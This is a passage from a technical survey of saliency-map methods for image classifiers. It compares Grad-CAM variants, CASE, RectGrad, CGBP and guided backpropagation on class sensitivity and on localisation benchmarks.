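The researchers drew 1,000 validation images for each combination of network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. The datasets were ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The baselines were Grad-CAM and four variants that weight the feature maps differently. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet, and a method passes if its p-value is below 0.05.

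| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM's failure on three networks can be consistent with its clear separation of the tiger cat from the boxer, because the two tests compare different kinds of class pairs. In a photograph with one object, the network's top two classes are often two names for that object, such as "tabby" and "tiger cat". Both maps should then highlight the same animal, so a large overlap may be correct. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the two classes correspond to animals in different parts of the image.

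The choice of layer also matters. All the methods passed on DenseNet at its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. At the final normalisation layer, where nearly all channels were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed.

CASE changes Grad-CAM's gradient before it weights the feature maps. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a separate set of images, and averages their gradients with respect to the last feature maps. If $\gamma_u$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ the average for the rivals, CASE removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that lies along $\bar\gamma$:

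$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The map is the sum of the feature maps weighted by $\gamma_u^{\perp}$, with negative values set to zero.

This operation is a projection, which can give a very different result from plain subtraction. In the example with ears, muzzles and fur, the gradients for "cat" and "dog" are nearly at right angles, so CASE removes little when "dog" is the only rival. The weights for "cat" change from (0.5, −0.2, 0.5) to about (0.52, −0.25, 0.45). The dog's value falls from 30% of the cat's to 21%, whereas subtracting the dog's gradient would make it negative.

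Projection also fails when two classes have exactly opposite gradients, so that any pixel that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. Projection then leaves a blank map, while subtraction would double the signal. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no blank ones of this kind, but their networks had many classes, and the risk is greater in a network with only two.

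Low overlap alone does not show that a map is right, so Williamson and colleagues also covered the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. The average fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, 0.141 and 0.136 on ResNet, and 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG, with no significant difference on any network. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE, at 0.154 and 0.147. Williamson and colleagues also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its average fall in their table is 0.102, which is smaller than that of CASE.

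CASE thus becomes more sensitive to class with little loss in this test. Its success in the overlap test is less surprising than the p-values make it seem, because the network's second choice will often be one of the classes whose shared evidence CASE removes. Using one, three, five or ten confused classes made little difference to the overlap or the fall in probability.

### How the rival changes the question

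Each method subtracts something different and therefore answers a different question about the same image.

| Method | What it removes | Question for the class "cat" | Tested with guided backpropagation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation method of 2016 | maps of the other candidate classes | Which pixels belong to the cat and not to the other likely classes? | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | map of the negated class | What counts for "cat" more than against it? | yes |
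| Gu and colleagues | map of all other classes, or of the negated class | What sets "cat" apart from an average class, or from "not cat"? | only as a baseline, without contrast |
| Gu and Tresp | map of one chosen class | Why "cat" and not this class? | yes |
| Williamson and colleagues | evidence shared with often-confused classes | What is distinctive of "cat" among its usual rivals? | no |

An invented example makes the difference visible. Let an image have four regions: a cat's ears, its stripes, a dog and the background. The normalised guided maps for three classes are:

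| Class | Ears | Stripes | Dog | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Boxer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Tabby | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Subtracting the "boxer" map from the "tiger cat" map leaves 0.10 on both the ears and the stripes, so the whole cat stands out. Subtracting the "tabby" map instead leaves only the stripes, at 0.06. Both results are valid explanations of "tiger cat". A reader who sees only the second might conclude that the network ignores the ears, when the ears are better evidence for "tabby" than for "tiger cat".

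Subtracting the map of a more similar class gives a more specific comparison but a smaller signal. An error of 0.02 is a fifth of the difference from "boxer" but a third of the difference from "tabby". This may partly explain why Gu and colleagues still found similar maps for similar classes.

A rival class can also be a poor choice for a particular image. CASE chooses its rivals from mistakes across a whole dataset, so its rivals for "tiger cat" would probably be other cats. Subtracting their maps would then be unlikely to remove the dog from the map of a photograph showing a cat and a dog. Spreading the rival's score over the 999 other classes has a similar weakness, because the dog's class, "boxer", then accounts for only about a thousandth of the score. The segmentation method chooses its candidates from the image itself, which suits photographs with several objects.

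For a misclassified image, the most informative class to subtract is usually the correct one. If the network labels a vulture "kite", subtracting the "vulture" map can help show why the network favored "kite" over "vulture", while subtracting the "airliner" map would probably leave much of the bird. Anyone who publishes a difference map therefore needs to name both classes.

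## RectGrad: thresholding the backward signal

Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) changes the guided backpropagation rule so that a unit passes its signal only if it contributes enough to the score. Subtraction, by comparison, keeps the rule and compares its results for two classes. Kim, Seo and colleagues introduced RectGrad in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, mainly to remove noise from gradient maps. They also claimed that it overcomes guided backpropagation's insensitivity to class, but later tests contradict this.

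### Background that the network does not filter out

Kim and colleagues argue that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the network. A patch of grass can activate units in every layer even if it barely affects the output, and the gradient then flows back through those units to the grass.

To show that the gradient can mark useless pixels, they covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training picture with the same 10 × 10 patch of random noise and trained a network on the result. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on the normal pictures. The patch never varied, so it carried no information about the class, but the gradient maps still had non-zero values on it.

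They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but the experiment does not quite show this. The patch is useless for the task, but the network may still react to it. Training never included a different patch, so nothing taught the network to ignore changes to it. The gradient may correctly indicate that such a change would affect the logit.

In another experiment, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified pictures and blanked out the network's internal activations on either the object or the background. Blanking out the object had a larger effect on the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, so the background matters less to the decision. Yet the feature maps seemed to keep or drop object and background about equally often. The diagnosis depends on this observation, which they made by eye and did not quantify.

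They also followed the gradient back through the layers of Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. Background values were small near the output and grew with each multiplication on the way to the pixels. By then, some were too large for a threshold on the finished map to remove, so RectGrad applies its threshold at every layer. The effects of max-pooling and stride described earlier could cause part of this growth.

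### The rule

Let $h_i = \max(a_i, 0)$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $g_i$ the signal that arrives from above. RectGrad sends on

$$r_i = g_i\,\mathbb{1}[h_i g_i > \tau]$$

The product $h_i g_i$ estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. The threshold $\tau$ is a chosen percentile $q$ of these products, calculated separately for each layer because a single fixed threshold could block every signal in a layer where all the products are small. With $q = 98$, only the top 2% of units in each layer pass their signals. At the image, RectGrad multiplies each pixel's signal by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero.

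For three units, the rule gives:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incoming signal | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| Product | 0.6 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Passes with threshold 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Passes with threshold 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 is the most active, but the higher threshold blocks it because the score hardly depends on it. A unit that exceeds the threshold passes back its signal, not the product.

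Kim and colleagues justify using the product of activation and signal with the function $h_1 + 10h_2 - 100h_3 + 1000h_4$ at the point (3, 2, 1, 0). Selecting by highest activation would give $h_1$, which adds only 3, and selecting by largest signal would give $h_4$, which is inactive and adds nothing. The largest absolute product would give $h_3$, which lowers the score by 100, while the largest signed product would give $h_2$, which adds 20. When they used absolute products in all layers below the last, the maps often missed the object's distinctive features or marked the background.

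### Guided backpropagation as a special case

With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. An activation is never negative, so the product is positive only if the activation and the signal are both positive:

$$\mathbb{1}[h_i g_i > 0] = \mathbb{1}[a_i > 0]\,\mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]$$

The right-hand side contains the forward mask and the backward ReLU, so the same signals pass at every layer as in guided backpropagation. The signal that reaches pixel $i$ is therefore the guided value $G_i$, and after RectGrad's last step the pixel's score is $\max(0, x_i G_i)$. Adding a small constant to every activation gives the deconvnet instead, because the sign of the product of activation and signal then depends only on the signal.

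Multiplying by $x_i$ also affects the map. A guided value of 2 becomes 1 at a pixel with the value 0.5 and 0 at a pixel with the value −0.5. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a mid-grey pixel had the value 0 and disappeared from the map however strong its signal was.

The special case covers a wide range of $q$. On photographs of cabbage butterflies, the maps were unreadable at $q = 0$, improved up to $q = 20$ and then hardly changed until $q = 80$. Kim and colleagues suggest that most activations, and therefore most products, are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero throughout that range. Below that range the threshold is negative, so even inactive units, whose products are zero, pass their signals. This probably explains the unreadable maps. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, they showed mainly the spots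 on its wings.

### Image recovery with a threshold

Kim and colleagues argue that the image-recovery proof should not apply to RectGrad because the product of activation and signal does not follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold differs between layers. But the first reason also holds at a threshold of zero, where the signal at the pixels is the guided map itself.

The argument also fails in the random network with one hidden layer. RectGrad keeps filter $w_i$ at patch $y_j$ if $v^c_{ij}\,(w_i \cdot y_j) > \tau$. For a positive threshold, this condition depends on the filter only through its component along the patch, so a filter and its mirror image are still kept together. As in the original proof, the expected signal therefore points along the patch for every class, and the threshold adds no information about the class. It makes the result noisier by leaving fewer filters to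 average, and it removes faint patches because their products are small.

### The adversarial test and the other scores

Kim and colleagues tested RectGrad's class sensitivity on ImageNet photographs, using an adversarial test like the one by Nie and colleagues. RectGrad's maps changed a lot after the attack, and Kim and colleagues judged that only RectGrad's maps fitted the new labels. For some photographs, though, RectGrad's map hardly changed, and neither did the other methods' maps. They concluded that RectGrad is at least as class-sensitive as the other methods.

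In the RectGrad paper's numerical tests on CIFAR-10, RectGrad put the least attribution on the background of the 100 outlined pictures. Both RectGrad and DeepLIFT put little on the noise patch. Two other tests retrained networks on altered pictures. In "remove and retrain", the test mentioned earlier, accuracy should fall. "Keep and retrain" removes the pixels with the lowest scores instead, so accuracy should hold up. The table gives a summary area for each test, and lower is better in both.

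| Method | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad clearly did best at finding pixels that the network can do without, but in the removal test it beat the gradient multiplied by the input by only 0.0023. Multiplying by the input improved the plain gradient by 0.016, so it may also explain much of RectGrad's advantage over guided backpropagation. Comparing RectGrad with guided backpropagation multiplied by the input would isolate the effect of the threshold, but that comparison is missing.

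*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) repeated the removal test with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs in 500 classes. RectGrad did about as well as guided backpropagation on both. The two methods mostly marked edges, and the objects were still recognisable after half the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM marked whole objects, and removing the pixels it marked lowered accuracy much further.

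None of these scores measures class sensitivity, because each picture has only one label.

### Why the two tests of class sensitivity disagree

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues count RectGrad, with the recommended $q = 98$, among the methods that ignore later layers. Khakzar and colleagues found the same on ResNet-50. The adversarial test seemed to show the opposite because it changes the image as well as the class, as does the panda example of Nie and colleagues.

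Let $M(x, c)$ be the map for class $c$ on image $x$. An attack changes the image to $x'$ and the predicted class from $c$ to $d$. One can split the change in the map into two parts:

$$M(x', d) - M(x, c) = \big[M(x', d) - M(x, d)\big] + \big[M(x, d) - M(x, c)\big]$$

The second bracket is the effect of changing the class while the image stays fixed, which the random-logit test measures. If it is close to zero, the change after an attack comes almost entirely from the first bracket, the effect of the altered pixels.

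RectGrad's threshold can make the first bracket large. With a threshold of 1, a unit with a product of 1.01 passes its signal and one with 0.99 does not. If the attack lowers the first product by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, only the second unit passes its signal, and the map can highlight a different part of the image. Guided backpropagation has no such threshold among strongly positive contributions, so small changes in the image affect its map more gradually.

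The results also come from different networks and measures. Sixt and colleagues used SSIM, which gives high scores to blank regions, and a RectGrad map at $q = 98$ is mostly blank. Khakzar and colleagues used rank correlation on 1,000 ImageNet images. Two mostly blank maps with bright pixels in unrelated places would have a rank correlation near zero, so blank regions alone don't explain RectGrad's failure in that test.

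Khakzar and colleagues also used the product of activation and signal in PruneGrad, which passed the test. PruneGrad multiplies each unit's activation by its true gradient and removes the units whose products are smallest in absolute value, typically 70% of all units. The map is the true gradient of the remaining network, and it changed with the weights about as much as an ordinary gradient map. PruneGrad keeps strong negative contributions, while RectGrad discards them at every layer. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that selecting units by their products does not in itself cause the insensitivity.

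### A class mask inside the backward pass

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Class Activation Map Guided Backpropagation for Discriminative Explanations*, tested RectGrad on a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant. On VGG-16, the map for "African elephant" highlighted the zebra. Removing the zebra raised the elephant's logit from 17.2 to 20.6, so the map had highlighted something that lowered the score.

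They traced the error to the last ReLU of the convolutional part. Even with a threshold at the 99.9th percentile, some signals on the zebra got through. RectGrad applies the threshold to each unit separately, and a region that counts against a class overall can still contain a few units with high products.

Suppose the products of three channels are 2, 2 and 1.5 at the elephant's position, and 3, −4 and −2 at the zebra's. A threshold of 1.8 passes two units on the elephant and one on the zebra, even though the zebra's three products sum to −3 and its position therefore counts against "elephant".

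Their method, Class activation map Guided Back Propagation (CGBP), makes use of these totals:

1. Start from the softmax probability of the class and send the true gradient back to the last convolutional layer.
2. Multiply each activation there by its gradient. At each position, add up the positive products to get $P$ and the sizes of the negative products to get $N$.
3. For the target map, keep only positions where $P$ exceeds both $N$ and a threshold. The threshold is the mean of $P$ over all positions, counting $P$ as zero wherever it does not exceed $N$. Within the remaining positions, keep only units whose products also pass the usual percentile.
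4. Build a "hostile" map in the same way from positions where $N$ is larger and from the most negative products.
5. Send both sets of signals down to the pixels by RectGrad, scale the two maps to the same range, and keep the target map only where it exceeds the hostile one.

In the example, $P = 5.5$ and $N = 0$ on the elephant, while $P = 3$ and $N = 6$ on the zebra. The target signal starts only from the elephant, and the zebra can contribute only to the hostile map.

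Guided Grad-CAM applies its mask to the finished map, so any pixel where the mask is zero is also zero in the product. CGBP can't guarantee this because it masks the signal before it reaches the pixels. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on a region 196 pixels wide, so a signal that starts on the elephant can still reach the zebra, and the comparison with the hostile map has to remove what leaks through. However, masking early keeps the coarse grid from cutting directly into the fine detail, and it lets the mask select different channels for two classes at the same position. Selecting different channels could in principle separate two breeds of cat, but everything below the mask still follows RectGrad, which tends to lose such differences.

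Liu and colleagues scored the maps on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Insertion and deletion work as described earlier. The two information curves are versions of insertion that account for how much information the partly restored image contains. One uses the class probability, and the other uses whether the answer is correct. Higher scores are better except for deletion.

| Network and measure | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad | CGBP |
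|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, probability curve | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.570 |
| VGG-16, accuracy curve | 0.471 | 0.492 | 0.607 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.622 | 0.634 | 0.679 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.060 | 0.121 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-101, probability curve | 0.601 | 0.663 | 0.675 |
| ResNet-101, accuracy curve | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| ResNet-101, insertion | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| ResNet-101, deletion | 0.118 | 0.164 | 0.159 |

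Liu and colleagues report gains of "10.3%" and "11.5%" for the two curves on VGG-16, but these are percentage points. On ResNet-101 the gains are only 1.2 and 1.3 points. One possible reason is that CGBP uses the true gradient in the dense layers of VGG-16, where RectGrad already applies its threshold, while ResNet-101 has no hidden dense layers. Starting the backward pass from the probability also brings in the rival classes before any mask applies. Liu and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the masks may account for only part of the gain.

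Guided backpropagation performs much better at deletion than RectGrad or CGBP. Liu and colleagues explain that both methods give most pixels a score near zero, so after the few bright pixels are removed, the order of removal is almost random.

The scores use one correct class per photograph, so the evidence that CGBP separates classes comes from examples. On a photograph of a black swan and a goldfish, other methods often marked the swan's head more strongly than the goldfish when explaining "goldfish", while CGBP marked the right animal for each class. Another photograph shows a tadpole, which VGG-16 misclassified as one of two kinds of newt. CGBP marked the head for "common newt" and the tail for "California newt". This case is harder because both classes refer to the same animal, but nobody checked the explanation by covering the head and the tail in turn.

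### Masks optimised for each image

RectGrad and CGBP still use fixed rules to decide which signals pass. In *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021) instead search for the best masks for each image and class.

For a fixed image, a ReLU network is a linear function, because each unit is either on or off. Leaving aside the network's constant terms, the gradient multiplied by the image adds up to the logit. The method gives every hidden unit, at every position and channel, a number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. One backward pass multiplies the signals by $\sigma$ and produces a positive part $z^+$ of the logit. Another multiplies them by $1 - \sigma$ and produces a negative part $z^-$. The remainder is $z^\sim = z - z^+ - z^-$. Gradient descent then looks for the masks that minimise

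$$z^- - z^+ + |z^\sim|$$

In a network with one hidden layer and two units that contribute 6 and −4 to a logit of 2, the best masks put the first unit entirely in the positive part and the second in the negative part, so the remainder is zero. In a deeper network, a path can pass through units from both groups, and the remainder collects such paths. Ruiz and colleagues interpret the remainder as information that does not help to identify the class. The final map adds the two masked gradients and multiplies the sum by the image, so it shows evidence both for and against the class.

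The objective rewards large amounts of evidence on both sides, so the map can exaggerate contributions that nearly cancel in the real network. It also penalises only the total of the remainder, which can be small when large contributions within it offset each other. The search takes 200 steps and about 20 seconds per image on the graphics card used in the experiments, while guided backpropagation takes a single backward pass.

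Ruiz and colleagues did not report pointing-game or bounding-box scores, because people and networks may rely on different pixels. Their closest test of class localisation was a complementary version of insertion for photographs with several labelled classes, which restores the lowest-scoring pixels first and measures the probabilities of the other classes present. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a good map for "dog" should give the cat the lowest values, so the cat should appear early.

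| Test | Guided backpropagation | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Optimised masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL, VGG-16, insertion | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| PASCAL, VGG-16, complementary | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| PASCAL, ResNet-50, insertion | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PASCAL, ResNet-50, complementary | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16, insertion | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
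| ImageNet, ResNet-50, insertion | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Optimised masks outperform guided backpropagation in every row. In the complementary test on ResNet-50, they only slightly outperform Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM has no negative values to mark a rival. A coarse map that avoids the other objects in a photograph can be used to find them almost as well as an optimised mask.

On PASCAL with VGG-16, masks that only maximised $z^+$ scored 0.62 on insertion but 0.06 on the complementary test, the same as guided backpropagation. Adding the negative part, $z^-$, to the objective lowered the insertion score to 0.51 but raised the complementary score to 0.18. Improving the masks for positive evidence alone therefore did not help to identify the rival classes.

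Ruiz and colleagues also gave the last layer random weights and compared the maps before and after. The rank correlation was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and between −0.03 and 0.02 for the optimised masks. Random noise would also have a correlation near zero, but it would score worse than the masks on insertion. The masks depend on the last layer because their objective contains the logit, and therefore the weights that distinguish one class from another.

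## Localisation scores on natural and synthetic images

Most of the scores so far come from papers that each used their own images, networks and measures. A few benchmarks compare guided backpropagation with other methods under the same conditions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) used TorchRay to run the pointing game on seven earlier methods and its own. Rebuffi and colleagues used the same software to compare maps taken at different layers. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes where the right region is known in advance. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) joined photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of a map fell on the correct photograph.

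All scores in the table are percentages. Pointing scores give the percentage of hits, first on all images and then on only the difficult ones, in which the named class is small and another class is present. The trivial baseline is the centre of the image for pointing and a flat map for the other scores.

| Data and measure | Network | Trivial baseline | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
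|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007, pointing | VGG-16 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 67.5 / 44.2 | 75.9 / 53.0 | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, pointing | ResNet-50 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 90.4 / 82.3 |
| COCO 2014, pointing | VGG-16 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 54.2 / 49.0 |
| COCO 2014, pointing | ResNet-50 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 35.0 / 29.4 | 30.0 / 21.9 | 42.1 / 35.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
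| PASCAL VOC 2007, pointing, best layer | VGG-16 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 86.6 / 66.4 | not tested | 75.8 / 53.0 | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, pointing, best layer | ResNet-50 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 83.9 / 70.3 | not tested | 82.3 / 67.9 | 90.3 / 82.3 |
| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions, mass on the target | Relation Network | 2.6 | 49 | 18 | 58 | 9 |
| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions, top pixels on the target | Relation Network | 2.6 | 34 | 21 | 53 | 17 |
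| CLEVR-XAI, simple questions, mass on any object | Relation Network | 16 | 66 | 29 | 72 | 32 |
| CLEVR-XAI, complex questions, mass on the targets | Relation Network | 5 | 45 | 17 | 65 | 15 |
| 2 × 2 grid of ImageNet photographs, mass on the right tile | VGG-19, ResNet-152 | 25 | poor | not tested | poor | good |

The "best layer" rows come from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the other pointing scores come from Fong and colleagues. The grid results are described in words because Rao and colleagues plot them without giving numerical values.

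### Pointing at objects in photographs

On the full PASCAL set, guided backpropagation beats the image centre by only six to eight points, and the deconvnet does slightly worse than the centre. On the difficult images, guided backpropagation's lead over the centre grows to about 11 points on VGG-16 and 17 on ResNet-50. It also falls further behind Grad-CAM, with the gap growing from 11 to 21 points on VGG-16 and from 13 to 23 on ResNet-50.

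A method can beat the centre just by finding objects, without using information about the class. PASCAL marks objects with boxes, which often overlap. If a photograph shows a person on a horse, a peak on the saddle may lie in both boxes and count as a hit for either class. But if a photograph shows a large dog and a small bird, and the guided maps for both classes peak on the dog's head, the photograph adds a miss, because only the bird belongs to the difficult subset.

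One could measure this effect by scoring each map against the wrong class, for example by counting how often the "dog" map peaks on the bird. If the "dog" map hit the bird as often as the "bird" map did, the hits would contain no information about the class. None of these papers reports that control.

Neither guided backpropagation nor the plain gradient consistently scores higher. The gradient scores higher on the difficult PASCAL images with VGG-16, and Zhang and colleagues found that it scored much higher with GoogLeNet. Guided backpropagation scores higher with ResNet-50 on both datasets. This inconsistency may be partly because a single bright speck in a grainy gradient map can turn a hit into a miss.

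### Maps for the highest and lowest class

Rebuffi and colleagues also measured class sensitivity directly. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and used VGG-16 to draw two maps for each, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class. For a photograph of a corgi, the lowest-scoring class was "black widow spider". They computed the rank correlation between the two maps.

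For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer. The guided map therefore failed a test that is easier than telling a tiger cat from a boxer, because the network ranks the two classes compared here as far apart as possible. Excitation Backprop also failed. Its contrastive version had the correlation closest to zero.

Rebuffi and colleagues treat a correlation of zero as ideal because a map for an absent class should be uninformative, but this is debatable. Grad-CAM and other methods that sum signed values across channels had negative correlations, which they attribute to opposite evidence for the two classes. If the corgi's face lowers the score for "black widow spider", a map that keeps signs should show this, and the correlation should be negative. A correlation near 1 is hard to defend on either view.

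They also propose a remedy, meta-saliency, that works with any attribution method. Before drawing the map for a class, one takes a small training step that makes the network favour that class:

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss for the class on image $x$, and $\epsilon$ was 0.001. The map then comes from the altered network, so the method needs one more forward and backward pass. The correlation weakened for nearly all the methods. But the step is different for each class, so the two maps now come from slightly different networks, which accounts for some of the new difference between them. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a step towards an absent class to destroy the information in its map, and the spider map did become more random. A more random map for an absent class lowers the correlation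 without improving the map for a class that is present.

### Questions about synthetic scenes

A photograph can give the network clues outside the object, such as grass around a cow, so a map that marks the grass may be correct and still score as a miss. Arras and colleagues therefore used scenes with no such clues. Each scene has three to ten coloured shapes at random positions on a plain grey surface. A program writes questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and identifies the object that holds the answer. Their dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions with a single target object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several.

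The first measure is the share of the map's total mass that falls inside the target. The second is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the target, where n is the number of pixels in the target. The target of a simple question fills an average of 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a flat map would score about 2.6% on either measure.

Guided backpropagation put 58% of its attribution mass on the target, more than the gradient and far more than the deconvnet or Grad-CAM. Excitation Backprop reached 80%, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reached 85%. Arras and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is among the most accurate methods and say that this contradicts the results of the weight-randomisation tests.

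The maps are selective. Objects received 72% of the mass, and about four fifths of that fell on the target. A guided map that highlighted every object equally would have put only about a sixth of it there, in line with the target's share of the objects' total area.

This happens because the question enters the Relation Network only after its four convolutional layers, which process the image alone. Dense layers then combine every pair of positions in the last feature maps with an encoding of the question, and the network adds up the results for all pairs before it chooses an answer. Changing the question changes which units in the dense layers are active, so guided backpropagation uses a different forward mask for each question, whereas in an ordinary classifier it uses the same mask for every class.

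CLEVR-XAI measures sensitivity to the question but cannot detect insensitivity to the answer. Arras and colleagues always explained the answer that the network gave. Even if they had compared the maps for "metal" and "rubber" under the same question, both maps should have marked the sphere. A method that ignores the answer completely could therefore get a perfect score, so the high scores are compatible with the failed randomisation tests.

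In one example from Arras and colleagues, the guided map does follow the network's interpretation of the scene. The network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and the guided map, like all the others, assigned almost no relevance to the ball. They think the network had focused on a small brown cylinder instead. They excluded wrong answers like this one from the scores.

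Each modified rule was tested in two variants, one that changes every ReLU in the network and one that changes only those in the convolutional layers. Guided backpropagation scored about 10 points higher with every ReLU changed. The deconvnet scored near zero with every ReLU changed and about 15 points higher with only the convolutional ones changed.

The deconvnet's collapse follows from the network's design. The network sums the results for all pairs, so every pair receives the same backward signal, and the dense layers use the same weights for every pair. Without a forward mask to distinguish the pairs, every position gets the same signal. The network also has no max-pooling, so there are no switches to make the signal depend on the image. For a given answer, the resulting map is therefore the same for every image and question. If only the convolutional layers use the deconvnet rule, the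 true gradient in the dense layers still uses their forward masks, which encode the choice of object.

The same reasoning suggests why guided backpropagation loses nothing when it drops negative signals in the dense layers: the forward mask has already selected the object. In Grad-CAM, dropping these signals made the maps worse at distinguishing classes.

### Photographs joined into a grid

The grid test measures class localisation more directly. Rao and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence. They then explained the class of one photograph and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on its tile. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), which used an earlier version of the benchmark, had already found that backpropagation-based methods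 score poorly when they compute the map at the input pixels.

A map that ignores the class cannot beat the baseline on this test. If the map is the same for all four classes, the shares on the four tiles add up to 100%, so their average is 25%, however sharply the map outlines the objects. Pointing games and single-object box tests do not rule out above-baseline scores for such a map.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both localised poorly at the pixels, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. Rao and colleagues found similar trends in all seven networks they tested, including GoogLeNet and several kinds of ResNet. The gradient's map changes with the class but does not concentrate on that class's tile, so a map can depend on the class without showing where it is.

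LRP scored well at every layer, which seems odd given that its z+ rule also makes signals converge. But the version that Rao and colleagues used applies that rule only to the convolutional layers and treats positive and negative contributions equally in the dense ones. At the last convolutional layer, a wrong tile can have a few positive scores but a negative total, like the zebra in the RectGrad example. LRP passes all these scores back to the pixels, so the total stays negative, and the grid score counts only positive values. Guided backpropagation would drop the negative signals, and the tile would get positive values. LRP's pixel map mostly repeats the signs of the last convolutional layer, so Rao and colleagues doubt that its high score reflects everything the network computes.

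A grid score can also penalise a method for the network's behaviour. If two tiles show different breeds of dog, the network may well use one dog's fur as evidence for the other breed. Rao and colleagues therefore devised a stricter arrangement, DiFull, in which each tile has its own classification head with no connection to the other tiles, so any attribution to another tile must be wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to detect methods that mark a class wherever it appears.

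Guided backpropagation and the gradient both scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because no signal can travel back along a missing connection. Because Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole grid, it marked both copies of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score.

This is a fault in Grad-CAM, but the guided map would succeed whether or not it was sensitive to class. If a head is connected only to the top left tile, the guided maps for "dog" and "airliner" will both fall entirely on that tile. DiPart, an intermediate version in which each head also receives input from slightly beyond its tile, gave similar results.

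Fewer papers now use guided backpropagation as a baseline. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, for example, scores its maps by insertion and deletion and compares them with the plain gradient and several newer methods, but not with guided maps.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Localisation scores are based on the assumption that the network uses the object. The remove-and-retrain test, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require this assumption. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, which should reduce accuracy more than replacing pixels in random order.

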